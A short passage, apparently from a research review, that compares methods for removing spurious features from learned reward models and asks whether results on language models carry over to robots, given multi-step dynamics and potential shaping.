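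Other results carry over less easily. Crome can pair two answers with an unrelated question, but there is no obvious way to do the same with a robot's trajectory, and an edited trajectory must still obey the dynamics. Wang and colleagues' penalty requires sorting the data by a named feature, such as length, whereas Ovinnikov and colleagues' penalty requires only a label for which group of experts produced the data. The success or failure of Wang and colleagues' penalty on text is therefore weak evidence about Ovinnikov and colleagues' penalty.

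The language-model experiments also can't test transfer to new dynamics. When each answer is a single step, potential shaping adds the same constant to the reward of every answer to a prompt, so it never changes which answer is best. For a robot that acts over many steps, removing every spurious feature could still leave a shaped reward that fails when the robot's actions have different effects.
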